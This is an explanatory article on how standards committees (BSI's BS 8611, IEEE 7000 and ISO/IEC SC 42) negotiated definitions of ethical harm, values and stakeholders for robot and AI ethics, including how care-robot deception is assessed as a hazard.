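# How disputes over definitions in standards committees shaped robot and AI ethics standards

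## How standards committees agree on words, and why definitions matter

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out rules, guidance or definitions for common use. Most standards concern things like screw threads, plugs and data formats, but since 2010 standards committees have also addressed the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and application of robots, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. In 2016, the Standards Association of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, began its 7000 series on ethical concerns in technology. In 2017, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, whose standard on AI concepts and terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in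 2022.

These committees had to agree on words before they could agree on rules. They had to decide what counts as an ethical harm, when a machine is autonomous, and to whom it must be transparent. Dictionary definitions are not enough for an engineer who has to test a product, and philosophers still disagree on these questions, but the committees had to settle them, at least on paper, by a deadline.

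### What a definition does

A standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or a company's own claim of conformity binds someone to it. Within the standard, the verb determines how binding a sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a maker can pass over and still claim conformity, and "may" gives permission. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) set out this scale in the newsletter of KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards. They warn that in a dispute, a judge or a contract partner could still decide that a company knew of the non-binding content and ought to have observed it.

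Under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which covers drafting, a definition must not contain a requirement. But its wording must be able to replace the term wherever the term occurs, so a definition affects the meaning of every requirement that uses the term.

Changing a definition can change who must comply with a standard, even if the requirement stays the same. For example, a standard might have a single requirement, that the maker of a companion robot shall tell the buyer what the robot records. If an early draft defines a companion robot as a robot for keeping a person company at home, the requirement applies to the maker of a furry robot seal for lonely pensioners but not to the maker of a talking robot receptionist in a hotel. If a later draft defines it as a robot that can hold a conversation, the receptionist is covered and the seal, which can only squeak, no longer is. Someone who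 compared only the "shall" sentences in the two drafts would miss this change.

A definition that a few experts agree on for one standard can also be reused in others, and end up applying to products they never had in mind. SC 42 gives some of its documents the status of "horizontal deliverables", which are meant for use across many fields and committees. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the subcommittee approved requests to give thirteen documents that status at one meeting in Seoul, including a taxonomy of transparency. At the same meeting, it asked for a ballot on a second part of ISO/IEC 22989, with terminology for healthcare.

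### Who sits on the committees and who votes

BSI is the United Kingdom's national standards body. Trade associations, professional institutions, government departments and consumer groups nominate most of its committee members. The committees work by consensus and publish drafts for public comment. BSI also casts the British vote in ISO and IEC.

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) runs an individual process, in which each person has a vote, and an entity process, in which companies, universities and other organisations vote. The working group procedures of IEEE PSRC, a committee on the protection of power systems, provide for both. A working group drafts each standard, and a Standards Committee supervises the project from start to finish under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*.

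A weakness of the individual process is that a large firm could enrol fifty of its employees. IEEE SA has a due process clause that its committees may not modify. It recommends that during drafting a committee *should* strive for a balance of interests and avoid domination by any one organisation. For the final ballot it requires that there *shall* be a balance, with no single category of interest dominant.

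The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, and in their joint committees each country has one vote and individuals have none. The current rulebook, ISO/IEC's *Directives, Part 1* (2026), lets each national body choose its role in a given committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote and contribute, while an observing member, or O-member, receives the papers and may comment. National bodies also appoint experts to the working groups that write the text, but those experts act in a personal capacity. The rules therefore allow BSI, the British national body, to vote against a definition that a British engineer has spent a year arguing for in the working group.

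The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists more than 800 experts and 65 national bodies. It puts the number of P-members among those bodies at 40 in one place and 45 in another. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. Ethics entered the subcommittee's remit at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, when it resolved to include societal concerns in its programme of work after comments from ISO's technical management board.

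More than two dozen outside organisations have liaison status with SC 42, which lets them contribute but not vote. ISO lists the IEEE, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Commission among the liaisons at committee level. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law is a liaison to a working group only.

### One document from proposal to publication

Suppose that the companion-robot standard starts out in an ISO/IEC committee of SC 42's size. A national body submits a new work item proposal, if possible with a first draft attached. The P-members have twelve weeks to vote on it, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least five of the approving countries promise experts. (Four are enough in a committee with sixteen or fewer P-members.)

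A working group then prepares a working draft, which normally contains the first written definition of "companion robot". Once the group reaches consensus, its text becomes a committee draft, and the committee's members have eight to sixteen weeks to comment on it. This is the main stage for national comments on content, and the committee must respond to all of them. If the comments are extensive, the committee circulates a revised draft, and perhaps another after that.

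Once the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus, the text goes out as an enquiry draft. Every national body, including those that never joined the committee, then has twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

The quarter rule is often stricter than the two-thirds rule. If only 40 P-members vote, a draft with 29 votes in favour and 11 against fails, even though more than two-thirds support it. If ten other national bodies also vote in favour, the same 11 objections are only 22 per cent of the total, and the draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count, so a country that objects to a definition on moral grounds has to put its objection in technical form.

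A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the revised text can go out as a final draft for a six-week vote with the same majorities. The wording can no longer change at that stage. A national body can still vote against the text, but if the draft passes, the committee will not consider any comments until the next review. A national body may not make its approval conditional on a change at either vote. Publication follows within six weeks of approval. The committee must then decide within five years whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a first edition, and this review is one way a single term comes to have several published definitions.

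These procedures were revised recently. ISO (2026) announced that the new Directives would take effect on 5 October 2026, replacing the previous edition and the separate supplements of ISO, IEC and JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. ISO/IEC 22989 and SC 42's other early standards were therefore developed under older editions. The time limits have changed, and projects now have 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one extension of up to a year allowed for an international standard. None of the twenty changes that ISO considered most significant concerns the majorities required for an international standard.

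At IEEE, a balloting group votes on a draft once the working group has finished it. At least 75 per cent of the balloting group's members must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of those who respond must approve. A draft that fails goes back for more work, while one that passes goes, with the comments, to a review committee that checks it against IEEE SA's own rules and recommends whether to approve it. These percentages come from an encyclopedia article, doc.surf's *IEEE Standards Association*, so they are less reliable than the ISO/IEC figures, which come from the rulebook itself.

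ISO and IEC committees can also publish documents that need less agreement than an international standard.

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | Yes | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical specification | Yes | Two-thirds of the P-members voting |
| Publicly available specification | Yes, but it lasts six years at most | Simple majority of the P-members voting |
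| Technical report | No, information only | Simple majority of the P-members voting |
| IEEE standard | Yes | 75% of ballots returned, and 75% approval among them |

The Directives suggest that a committee fall back on a technical specification if it cannot resolve its technical disagreements in time. Documents with more force generally need larger majorities, but a publicly available specification can contain "shall" sentences and still needs only a simple majority.

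### What consensus means

Votes on the text come late, and before the enquiry draft nearly everything depends on consensus. ISO/IEC define consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake in the matter. The process must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but unanimity is not required.

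Almost every term in that definition requires judgement, which the Directives leave entirely to the committee's leadership. Opposition counts as sustained only if its holders state it at minuted meetings and maintain it, and only if they are an important part of an interest concerned. The leadership decides case by case what the interests are. It must try in good faith to resolve any sustained opposition, but such opposition is not a veto. If there is doubt about a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can be enough to advance it. A national body that still objects has eight weeks to appeal. An appeal against a draft is heard only if it raises a question of principle or the content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC, and work on the draft continues in the meantime.

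This gives the chair a good deal of responsibility, and it also affects how people draft. Wael Diab has chaired SC 42 since JTC 1 founded the subcommittee and appointed him, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. A definition that most experts like but one bloc keeps attacking is harder to advance than a looser one that nobody minds, and the same is true of "shall" sentences.

### What evidence there is of the debates

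Drafting in ISO and IEC produces extensive records, but hardly any of them are public. The secretariat compiles the comments on each committee draft, and after the enquiry vote it reports every comment with its own observations. SC 42's working documents require a login. The current Directives bar the media from meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on what others argued there. If a secretary records a meeting, the recording stays confidential, and the secretary must destroy it once the minutes are approved.

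The IEEE is more open. IEEE SA (2025) allows journalists into standards meetings if they identify themselves to the chair, who then announces their presence. Its committees also refuse any contribution with a confidentiality statement that would burden recipients.

For people outside the committees, the firmest evidence is the wording of the drafts and published standards. Many national bodies, including BSI, open drafts to public comment, and published editions stay on record. Comparing two versions shows that a definition changed and roughly when, but not whether anyone fought about it, because an editor tidying a sentence and a delegation threatening a negative vote can produce the same change.

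Committee resolutions reveal a little about disputes over definitions. The Seoul resolutions of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 passed unanimously except where the record notes otherwise. The record lists "Objections: United States" beside a second ballot on a proposed specification for "lightweight AI systems", but gives no reason. Another resolution rewords the scope of a document on human oversight, so that "human oversight" now refers to human control and monitoring of AI systems. The committee called this a clarification, but the resolution would look the same if experts had argued for months over whether oversight includes control. Unanimity at a plenary does not prove that there was no dispute, since many of these texts arrive as recommendations from working groups that have already argued over them.

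Participants' own articles and talks can explain why a committee preferred one word to another, which comparing texts cannot do. The people who write these accounts have often led the drafting, so they are well informed but also attached to the result. A convenor's account is good evidence of what that convenor was trying to do, but weaker evidence of what opponents thought, particularly where confidentiality rules forbid quoting them.

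Interview studies reach more people and usually protect their names. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) reports interviews with experts from JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money to take part. This affects definitions, because a comment on a draft has an effect only if someone writes it and defends it at the next meeting. Gornet's doctoral thesis, which also draws on an analysis of the law and of 436 AI ethics charters, concludes that even seemingly technical definitions carry value judgements, and that standards bodies keep their standards general to avoid making hard ones. The interviews are good evidence of how it feels to negotiate an AI standard, but they cover one European committee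 working under pressure from a new law, so they cannot establish why BSI, the IEEE or SC 42 chose a particular word.

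## BS 8611: treating ethical harm as a kind of hazard

BSI published BS 8611 in April 2016. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, belonged to the working group that drafted it. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, he calls it almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. He and other participants have written about the ideas behind it, so its origins are easier to trace than those of most standards. The guide goes back to five principles that a group of academics and others wrote on their own initiative in 2010.

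### The five principles of robotics

In September 2010, two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), held a retreat on robotics. Bryson (2016), who took part, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the funders feared the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The funders did not require a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the final day drafting rules.

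The group put its rules online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published them in a journal. Their starting point was the three laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. The group objected that such laws treat robots as if they were people. It addressed its own rules to the humans who design, sell and use robots:

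1. Nobody should design a robot mainly as a weapon, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Makers should not use deceptive design to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
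5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Describing some of the bargaining over these words, Bryson writes that a rule against killing suited the pacifist leanings of most people in the room, but that armies already used robots as weapons, and a principle everyone knew to be false would have carried less weight. The group therefore made an exception for national security. It also deleted a phrase that would have let owners or manufacturers build "self-defence" into a robot.

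Rule 4, on deception, was the hardest to express clearly, and Boden and colleagues report that the group spent a great deal of time on its phrasing. The group wrote every rule in both semi-legal and everyday language. The semi-legal version of Rule 4 requires transparency about the robot's machine nature, while the everyday version only rules out using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. Neither version forbids the illusion itself, and in its commentary the group accepts that a robot toy can comfort someone who is unable to keep a pet, and that it can even be desirable for a robot to seem intelligent. The group worried about a manufacturer who lets the owner grow attached to the toy and then claims that it has needs which cost money. It proposed that anyone should be able to "lift the curtain" and learn what the robot really is, perhaps from a bar code or a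 public register.

Some roboticists objected even to this limited rule, telling Bryson that their robots could not work without deception because a robot meant to relieve loneliness has to seem like company. She answers that this should be tested by experiment. People become attached to fictional characters and to objects that plainly cannot think, so emotional engagement may not need deception. If experiments showed that it did, she accepts that there would be a trade-off to debate. Other critics complained that the rule denies robots the chance to be more than ordinary machines. Bryson replies that an AI is an artefact by definition, and that if machines ever did become something more, describing them truthfully would still satisfy the rule.

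### From the principles to a British guide

The principles had no legal force and no obvious next step. The University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, which describes the effects of Winfield's research, credits them with prompting the BSI working group that wrote BS 8611. The university has an interest in making such a claim, but Boden and colleagues also write that the guide incorporates the principles. In a separate post, Bryson says she attended two or three of the BSI meetings as a "participating observer" before she left the country, and gives Winfield much of the credit for keeping attention on the principles.

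Bryson offers two entries in the guide as evidence of that influence. BS 8611 lists as ethical hazards both anthropomorphism and deception, "intentional or unintentional". This wording goes well beyond the 2010 rule, which concerned deceptive design that exploits vulnerable people. Under the guide, a designer has to consider deception even if nobody meant to deceive, nobody profits and the user is not especially vulnerable. Neither Bryson nor Winfield explains who proposed the wider wording, but it fits the way safety engineers think. They treat a loose cable as a trip hazard whether or not anyone intends a fall.

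BSI released a draft for public comment in 2015. Winfield was not sure that it would get any further, and told Elektor Magazine in *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics* that standardisation takes years and has many stages. BSI's catalogue entry for the draft, *Robots and robotic devices*, lists 26 pages and eight clauses. The contents list of the published guide, in SAI Global's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), has the same eight clauses, except that the title of clause 6 changed from "Ethics-related system design requirements" to "Ethics-related system design recommendations".

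Neither catalogue entry gives a reason for the change, which matters because only a requirement binds someone who claims conformity. The draft already had the word "guide" in its title. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), on the trade website MachineBuilding.net, the foreword to the published version explains that the document offers guidance and recommendations, and that nobody can claim compliance with it. A clause of "requirements" would have been inconsistent with that, and an editor could have changed the clause title for that reason alone. An industry objection to binding language could also explain the change. The two titles also do not show whether any sentence inside the clause changed from "shall" to "should".

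### Ethical harm, ethical hazard and ethical risk

The guide rests on three definitions, which Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, quote. An ethical harm is anything "likely to compromise" someone's psychological well-being, or the well-being of society and the environment. A hazard, in this ethical sense, is "a potential source of ethical harm". An ethical risk is the "probability of ethical harm occurring", which depends on how often and how severely someone is exposed to the hazard. (ISO's general definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, is much broader.)

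Apart from the word "ethical", BS 8611's approach comes from machine safety. An engineer assessing a saw identifies the blade as a hazard, estimates how likely it is to injure someone and how badly, fits a guard, and tests it. BS 8611 applies the same steps to hazards such as deception and loss of privacy. It refers designers to ISO 12100, the standard on risk assessment for machinery, and to ISO 14971, its counterpart for medical devices. Winfield points out that the idea is older than robotics, since research ethics committees have long done much the same for experiments on people.

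*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* shows that the later clauses closely follow the safety model. Designers should start with "inherently ethical design", the counterpart of designing a machine without sharp edges. Where that is not practicable, they should add safeguards, and the manual should give users the ethical information they need. The aim is to make ethical risks "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase safety engineers have used for decades. As a general principle, a robot should pose no greater ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing.

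The definitions have some odd consequences. The definition of ethical harm leaves out physical well-being, yet most physical hazards also count as ethical hazards because they can cause fear and stress. The guide also calls for an assessment of *perceived* harm, so a robot arm that could never hit anyone can still pose an ethical risk if it frightens the people beside it. Because the definition ties ethics to well-being, a lie is an ethical harm under BS 8611 only if it is likely to damage someone's well-being or society's. Many philosophers would say that lying to someone wrongs them even if they never find out and are happier for it, but such a lie would be hard to class as an ethical harm under the guide.

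### The twenty hazards

The 2016 guide centres on a four-page table of 20 ethical hazards. The table matches each hazard with a risk, a way to mitigate it, a comment, and a way to check that the mitigation works. The hazards fall into four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Winfield's examples from the societal group include loss of trust, deception, invasion of privacy, addiction to robots and loss of employment. The table also lists the hazard of a robot wrongly "trusting" a human. The risk is that a malicious or incompetent person takes control, and the mitigation is to give the robot a model of appropriate human control.

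BS 8611 lists ethical hazards without forbidding them, though some early readers took the list as a set of bans. IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe* reported that under the guidelines robots "cannot be capable of deception". The guide contains no such ban and could not enforce one. Winfield said in Robohub's *Do no harm, don't discriminate* that BS 8611 "basically sets out how to do an ethical risk assessment of a robot".

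Deception by a care robot illustrates how such an assessment works. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, studied a humanoid robot called Ari in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. One function they imagined for it was to notice signs of loneliness in a person's face and activity, and to offer them a video call with a relative.

To identify hazards, the team borrowed a technique from the chemical industry, which is to take each function of a system and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or the opposite. They asked what would happen if Ari had more autonomy than its user realised. It might learn by itself when she wants to be monitored and stop watching at other times, while she went on believing that it was watching her. The team recorded this hazard as deception, although nobody had set out to mislead her.

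*Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaches for older adults, describes three other ways a care robot can deceive. People may be wrong about who or what is behind the machine, for example if they think a doctor reads what they type to a medical chatbot. They may take programmed expressions of feeling for real ones, and some older people may fear that their robot will forget them while they are away. They may also mistake the robot for something else, such as a living pet.

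Estimating the risk is mostly a matter of judgement. Winfield and Winkle assessed an imaginary robot teddy bear, RoboTed, and judged the likelihood that a child would come to believe it had feelings for her to be "medium", on a scale of low, medium and high. They note that there are no agreed measures for psychological hazards such as trusting a robot too much. Cultural differences make the estimate harder still, because the same behaviour may be less risky for some people than for others.

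To mitigate this hazard, Winfield and Winkle suggest giving RoboTed a chatbot that avoids phrases such as "I like you". Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues used BS 8611 on a real nursing robot and proposed limiting its resemblance to a human and giving it a functional look (*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, 2022).

The guide offers six methods for verifying a mitigation: trying the robot out with users, verifying its software, consulting experts, running compliance tests, assessing its legal position, and assessing its economic and social effects. Nielsen and colleagues assigned hardware and software checks to design matters, such as how human the robot looks, and user validation to questions about how patients experience treatment by it.

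For Ari, a designer's entries for deception might look like this:

| What the user wrongly believes | Possible mitigation | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is watching over her when it is not | A light that shows when monitoring is on | Software test, then trials to see if users notice the light |
| The robot cares about her | No phrases that imply feelings | Review of the robot's phrases, then interviews with users |
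| A nurse is speaking through the robot | A different voice for human callers | Trials with people who have memory problems |

The example also shows why the guide has a separate passage on robots that learn. Two identical Aris in two homes could learn to behave differently and pose different risks. Designers and operators should therefore have a way to identify such changes in each robot.

### What changed in 2023

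BSI's robotics committee reopened the guide because new types of robot had raised new ethical issues since 2016, according to BSI's proposal for the revision, *Robots and robotic devices*. A draft for comment followed in October 2022, and the new edition replaced the old one in March 2023. The revision updated Table 1 (hazards), clause 5 (ethical guidelines) and clause 7 (verification and validation) to help users identify ethical risks (BSI, 2023). The other changes were editorial corrections and renumbering. BSI does not specify which hazards the committee added, removed or reworded.

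The three central definitions appear to be unchanged in the 2023 edition. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) cites that edition and gives the definitions in the same words as before. The paper also mentions 20 hazards in four groups, but that passage repeats Winfield's description of the 2016 edition word for word, so it is weak evidence that the updated table still has 20.

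In the proposal, ethical hazards include "psychological, social and environmental hazards", while BSI's description of the finished edition mentions only psychological and social ones. The omission may just be a result of summarizing, since the definition of ethical harm still includes environmental well-being. The description also leaves out the proposal's warning that the suggested mitigations may not be sufficient in every situation.

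### Moral disagreement and practical use

Deception is harder to classify as a hazard than an overheating battery, which an engineer can list and go straight on to remedy because nobody would defend it. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, a systematic review of research on robots in the care of older people, lists deception among the questions that are not clearly either a hazard or an opportunity. Some of the studies it covers suggest that patients may be less stressed, and may communicate more with their relatives, if carers accept a degree of deception. Whether the benefit justifies the deception remains unresolved in that literature.

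A hazard table cannot settle whether it is wrong to make a robot seem alive. BS 8611 defines ethics as a "common understanding of principles that constrain and guide human behaviour", and there is no common understanding on this question. By listing deception as a hazard, the committee put the burden of justification on anyone who wants a robot to seem alive, but it did not show that they are wrong. The test of whether a risk is as low as "reasonably practicable" does not help much, because someone still has to decide how much comfort it is reasonable to give up for honesty. The drafters seem to have known this. In Clause 7, they acknowledge that a precise ethical specification for a robot may be hard to obtain, and that validating a robot's ethics could give different results with different users.

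One reply is that designers can use such a list long before philosophers agree. When Winfield and Winkle assessed RoboTed, a robot teddy bear, they proposed making it need sleep so that a child could not play with it endlessly. They also recommended removing a feature that let parents watch and speak through the toy, because parents might come to rely on it. The example is limited as evidence, however, because RoboTed does not exist and Winfield helped to write the guide.

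The nursing project is better evidence because it involved a separate team, in Germany, that was building a robot to help nurses reposition and hold bedridden patients. The researchers listed ethical risks from the literature and their own team, then added concerns from focus groups with 16 nurses and interviews with eight patients and relatives. They entered the ethical risks into the same ISO 14971 analysis as the project's other risks. Nielsen and colleagues found the structure helpful and thought it gave the ethics work a chance to influence the design, when it might otherwise have only commented on it. They also found that BS 8611 offers little practical method for each step, leaves researchers to work out how to involve users, and focuses on what could go wrong more than on what the robot might do well.

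The people the researchers consulted disagreed. One nurse felt that the robot's camera would mean being monitored a bit, while another saw no problem with it at all. Several nurses feared that the robot's appearance would put patients off, and participants suggested giving it a name and making it look less industrial. These suggestions work against the researchers' own remedy for deception, which was to make the robot less like a person. A risk table can list both risks, but the designers still have to choose how the robot will look.

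The list is also incomplete. Winfield and Winkle found hazards it lacked, including weak security and robots that nobody can repair. In a structured discussion, Menon and colleagues added the possibility that a user starts to doubt her own feelings because Ari keeps telling her she seems lonely. The five participants were the authors themselves, so the exercise shows that such a discussion can identify new hazards, but not how often it would do so among ordinary users.

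A later assessment of a real toy shows how much still depends on the assessors. In *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues repeated the RoboTed exercise and then examined Purrble, a plush animal sold to help children manage their emotions. Purrble has a fast, anxious-seeming heartbeat that slows when a child strokes it, and children calm themselves by soothing it. The child projects any feelings onto the toy, which contains a simple counter that gains one point for a stroke and loses 20 if someone turns the toy upside down.

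For RoboTed, the team listed deception as a medium risk and advised against any language that suggests feelings. Purrble is designed to seem to have feelings, but deception does not appear in its hazard table. The nearest entry is that a child may feel responsible for the toy, which the team rated as a low risk because Purrble is not too needy. The team may have been right to treat the two toys differently, since Purrble never claims in words to love anyone and helps through its apparent distress. But the definitions in BS 8611 do not settle when an illusion is acceptable, so the team had to decide that itself.

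## IEEE 7000: defining values and ethics for engineers

IEEE 7000-2021 sets requirements for how a company finds out what people value, ranks those values and turns them into specifications. A company can claim to meet these requirements. The standard has no table of ethical hazards like the one in BS 8611.

### From Ethically Aligned Design to the 7000 series

The IEEE Standards Association launched a global initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems in April 2016. Winfield, who co-chaired the initiative's committee on general principles, noted in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) that most earlier initiatives of this kind had been national. The initiative's main product was a document also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*. A draft for public discussion came out in December 2016, followed by a second draft in 2017. The third version, published in 2019, is labelled "First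 Edition".

According to Winfield, more than 1,000 volunteers on thirteen committees worked on the document. Each committee was also responsible for proposing new standards, which had led to 14 working groups by 2019. One of these, P7001 on transparency, responded directly to a principle in the document.

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) has eight principles: human rights, well-being, data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. Seven use the word "shall", and transparency uses "should". Neither word is binding here, because the document offers recommendations for governments, businesses and the public to consider. The standards were meant to turn such principles into something an engineer could follow. For timing reasons, the 2019 text left out three planned chapters, on autonomous weapons, extended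 reality, and the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

The initiative also changed its term for the technology. The subtitle of the first draft of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) refers to "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems". By the second draft, IEEE had renamed the initiative after "Autonomous and Intelligent Systems" (A/IS). According to an endnote in the 2019 text, the authors prefer to avoid "the vague term 'AI'" where they can so that the ethical considerations apply as broadly as possible.

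The new term is broader than "AI" but hardly more precise. The principles cover driverless cars, care robots, medical diagnosis software and chatbots, and a maker cannot easily escape them by arguing that its product is not AI. The endnote does not record who proposed the change or whether anyone objected.

### Value, ethical value and stakeholder

P7000, the first project in the series, began in 2016. StandICT.eu, a website that tracks information technology standards, gives the project's earlier scope as a process model that engineers can use to "address ethical consideration" during design. In the published text, which ISO and IEC later adopted as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), engineers can "include consideration of ethical values". This wording is weaker, since a team can consider a value and then decide against it. The published scope also has a new sentence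 stating that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. The wording alone does not show why the group changed the scope.

*Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering* (Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, 2024) quotes the standard's main definitions. A value is a "conception that influences the selection from available modes, means and ends of action". This definition does not require a value to be good, so speed, thrift and even greed could qualify. The standard defines an ethical value more narrowly, as a value "in the context of human culture" that helps people judge right and wrong. The definition does not specify which culture, but the standard's introduction refers to the culture where the system will be used.

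An ethical value requirement, or EVR, is an "organizational or technical requirement" that serves a value relevant to the system. Stakeholders and a conceptual analysis establish which values are relevant. The term links ethics to ordinary engineering, because engineers already know how to design and test for a requirement. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), an earlier paper on the method by Sarah Spiekermann and Till Winkler, used the same abbreviation for "Ethical Value Quality Requirement".

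Stakeholders include both the people who use a system and those it affects indirectly. In a shop that tracks its customers, for example, they would include sales assistants and passers-by. But the standard's abstract refers to communication with "selected stakeholders", and the organisation selects them. A company could therefore follow the definitions and consult only people who like its product.

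### The process, step by step

Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, was vice-chair of the working group, and Winkler was a member. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the finished method using the example of a fashion shop that wants to track where older customers are inside the store.

The team first writes a *concept of operations*, a broad outline of what the organisation intends the system to do. For the shop, it might state that a customer's phone reports her location and that staff can see it on a tablet. The team also studies the place where people will use the system. A "Value Lead" who knows both ethics and engineering guides the work, but everyone on the project is supposed to take part, so the Value Lead is not "the person in charge of ethics".

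The team and a broad group of stakeholders then look for values, using three questions from moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism: if many people used the system, which values would it help or harm?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do to people's character in the long run?
- Duty ethics: which personal principles does it affect that the team thinks society should preserve?

For the shop, the first question might bring up helpfulness and jobs. The second might bring up whether people grow used to being watched, and the third might lead to a rule against following anyone secretly. If the local culture has its own philosophical or spiritual tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

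People identify many relevant values even for simple systems. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 possible harms to values and 63 values that the platform could promote.

The team groups these values into clusters. Each cluster has a *core value*, which people want for its own sake, and several *value demonstrators*, which are ways the core value is expressed or undermined. Stakeholders rarely think of everything. When asked about privacy, they may mention secret recordings and the sale of their data but miss other principles in EU data protection law. The team fills these gaps from the law and the philosophical literature.

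Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters by seven criteria:

1. Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The organisation does not treat people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking under their own principles.
4. The ranking respects the organisation's stated ethical principles, if it has any.
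5. The organisation can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
6. The system preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. The organisation has considered existing ethical guidelines.

Each value demonstrator then becomes an EVR. The team asks what could prevent the system from meeting it, and designs a *control*, or countermeasure, against each threat. If the system puts health or security at stake, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records the risk that remains. Some EVRs need no technology. For example, a shop with too few staff to answer a help button needs more staff.

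For the shop, two chains from value to system could look like this:

| Stage | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| Core value | Helpfulness | Privacy |
| Value demonstrator | Quick access to a sales assistant | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | A customer who asks for help gets it within two minutes | A customer can understand the tracking and refuse it without help |
| Threat | She cannot find the right menu, or no assistant is free | The notice is long and in small print |
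| Control | A big green help button, and more staff | One short screen in large type, with tracking off until she agrees |

The button, the extra staff and the need for understandable consent come from Spiekermann and Winkler; the other details are illustrations. The team numbers every link and records the chain in a *Value Register*. If someone later proposes removing the green button to tidy up the screen, the team can check the register to see which value would suffer. A separate, parallel process called transparency management covers how the organisation shares this information.

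The method works best when the team knows where people will use the system. The standard gives a generic camera system and a computer chip with many possible uses as examples of poor candidates.

### Disagreements in the working group

IEEE 7000 took five years to develop. The work started from Spiekermann's textbook on ethical IT, and she wrote the first draft in the summer of 2017. In *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022), she reports that the group answered more than a thousand comments in three ballots before the IEEE approved the seventh draft in June 2021. The working group had 34 members. In the ballot, 77 people voted and 93 per cent approved, above the required 75 per cent.

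Spiekermann remembers the project as one of the most painful of her life. Members argued fiercely about what "design" means, whether an ethical system may ever fail, and how an invisible thing like a value gets into a machine. They also debated whether pursuing profit is compatible with ethics. Her account does not record who took which side.

After two surveys of its members, the group decided early on that the standard should not be mainly about "better AI" or ethical algorithms, because that would have narrowed its mission considerably. The wider scope matches the broad term in *Ethically Aligned Design* and means that IEEE 7000 applies to an ordinary booking system as much as to a chatbot.

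#### Whose values count

Spiekermann wanted teams to discover values by talking to people, without starting from a list of principles. *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann, 2021) compares how two voice assistants responded in 2017 when a user said "I am so sad". Amazon's Alexa replied that it wished it had arms to cuddle the user, while Yandex's Russian assistant replied that nobody had said life was fun. The choice between compassion and toughness could affect children who grow up with such a device, but neither value appears on the usual lists of AI principles.

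She also argues that lists narrow people's thinking. One group of students read a list before they analysed the fashion shop's app, and named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group had no list but visited the shop, where older customers cared most about getting help and minded the tracking less if they got help in return. This is weak evidence against lists, because only the second group talked to customers, which could explain the whole result.

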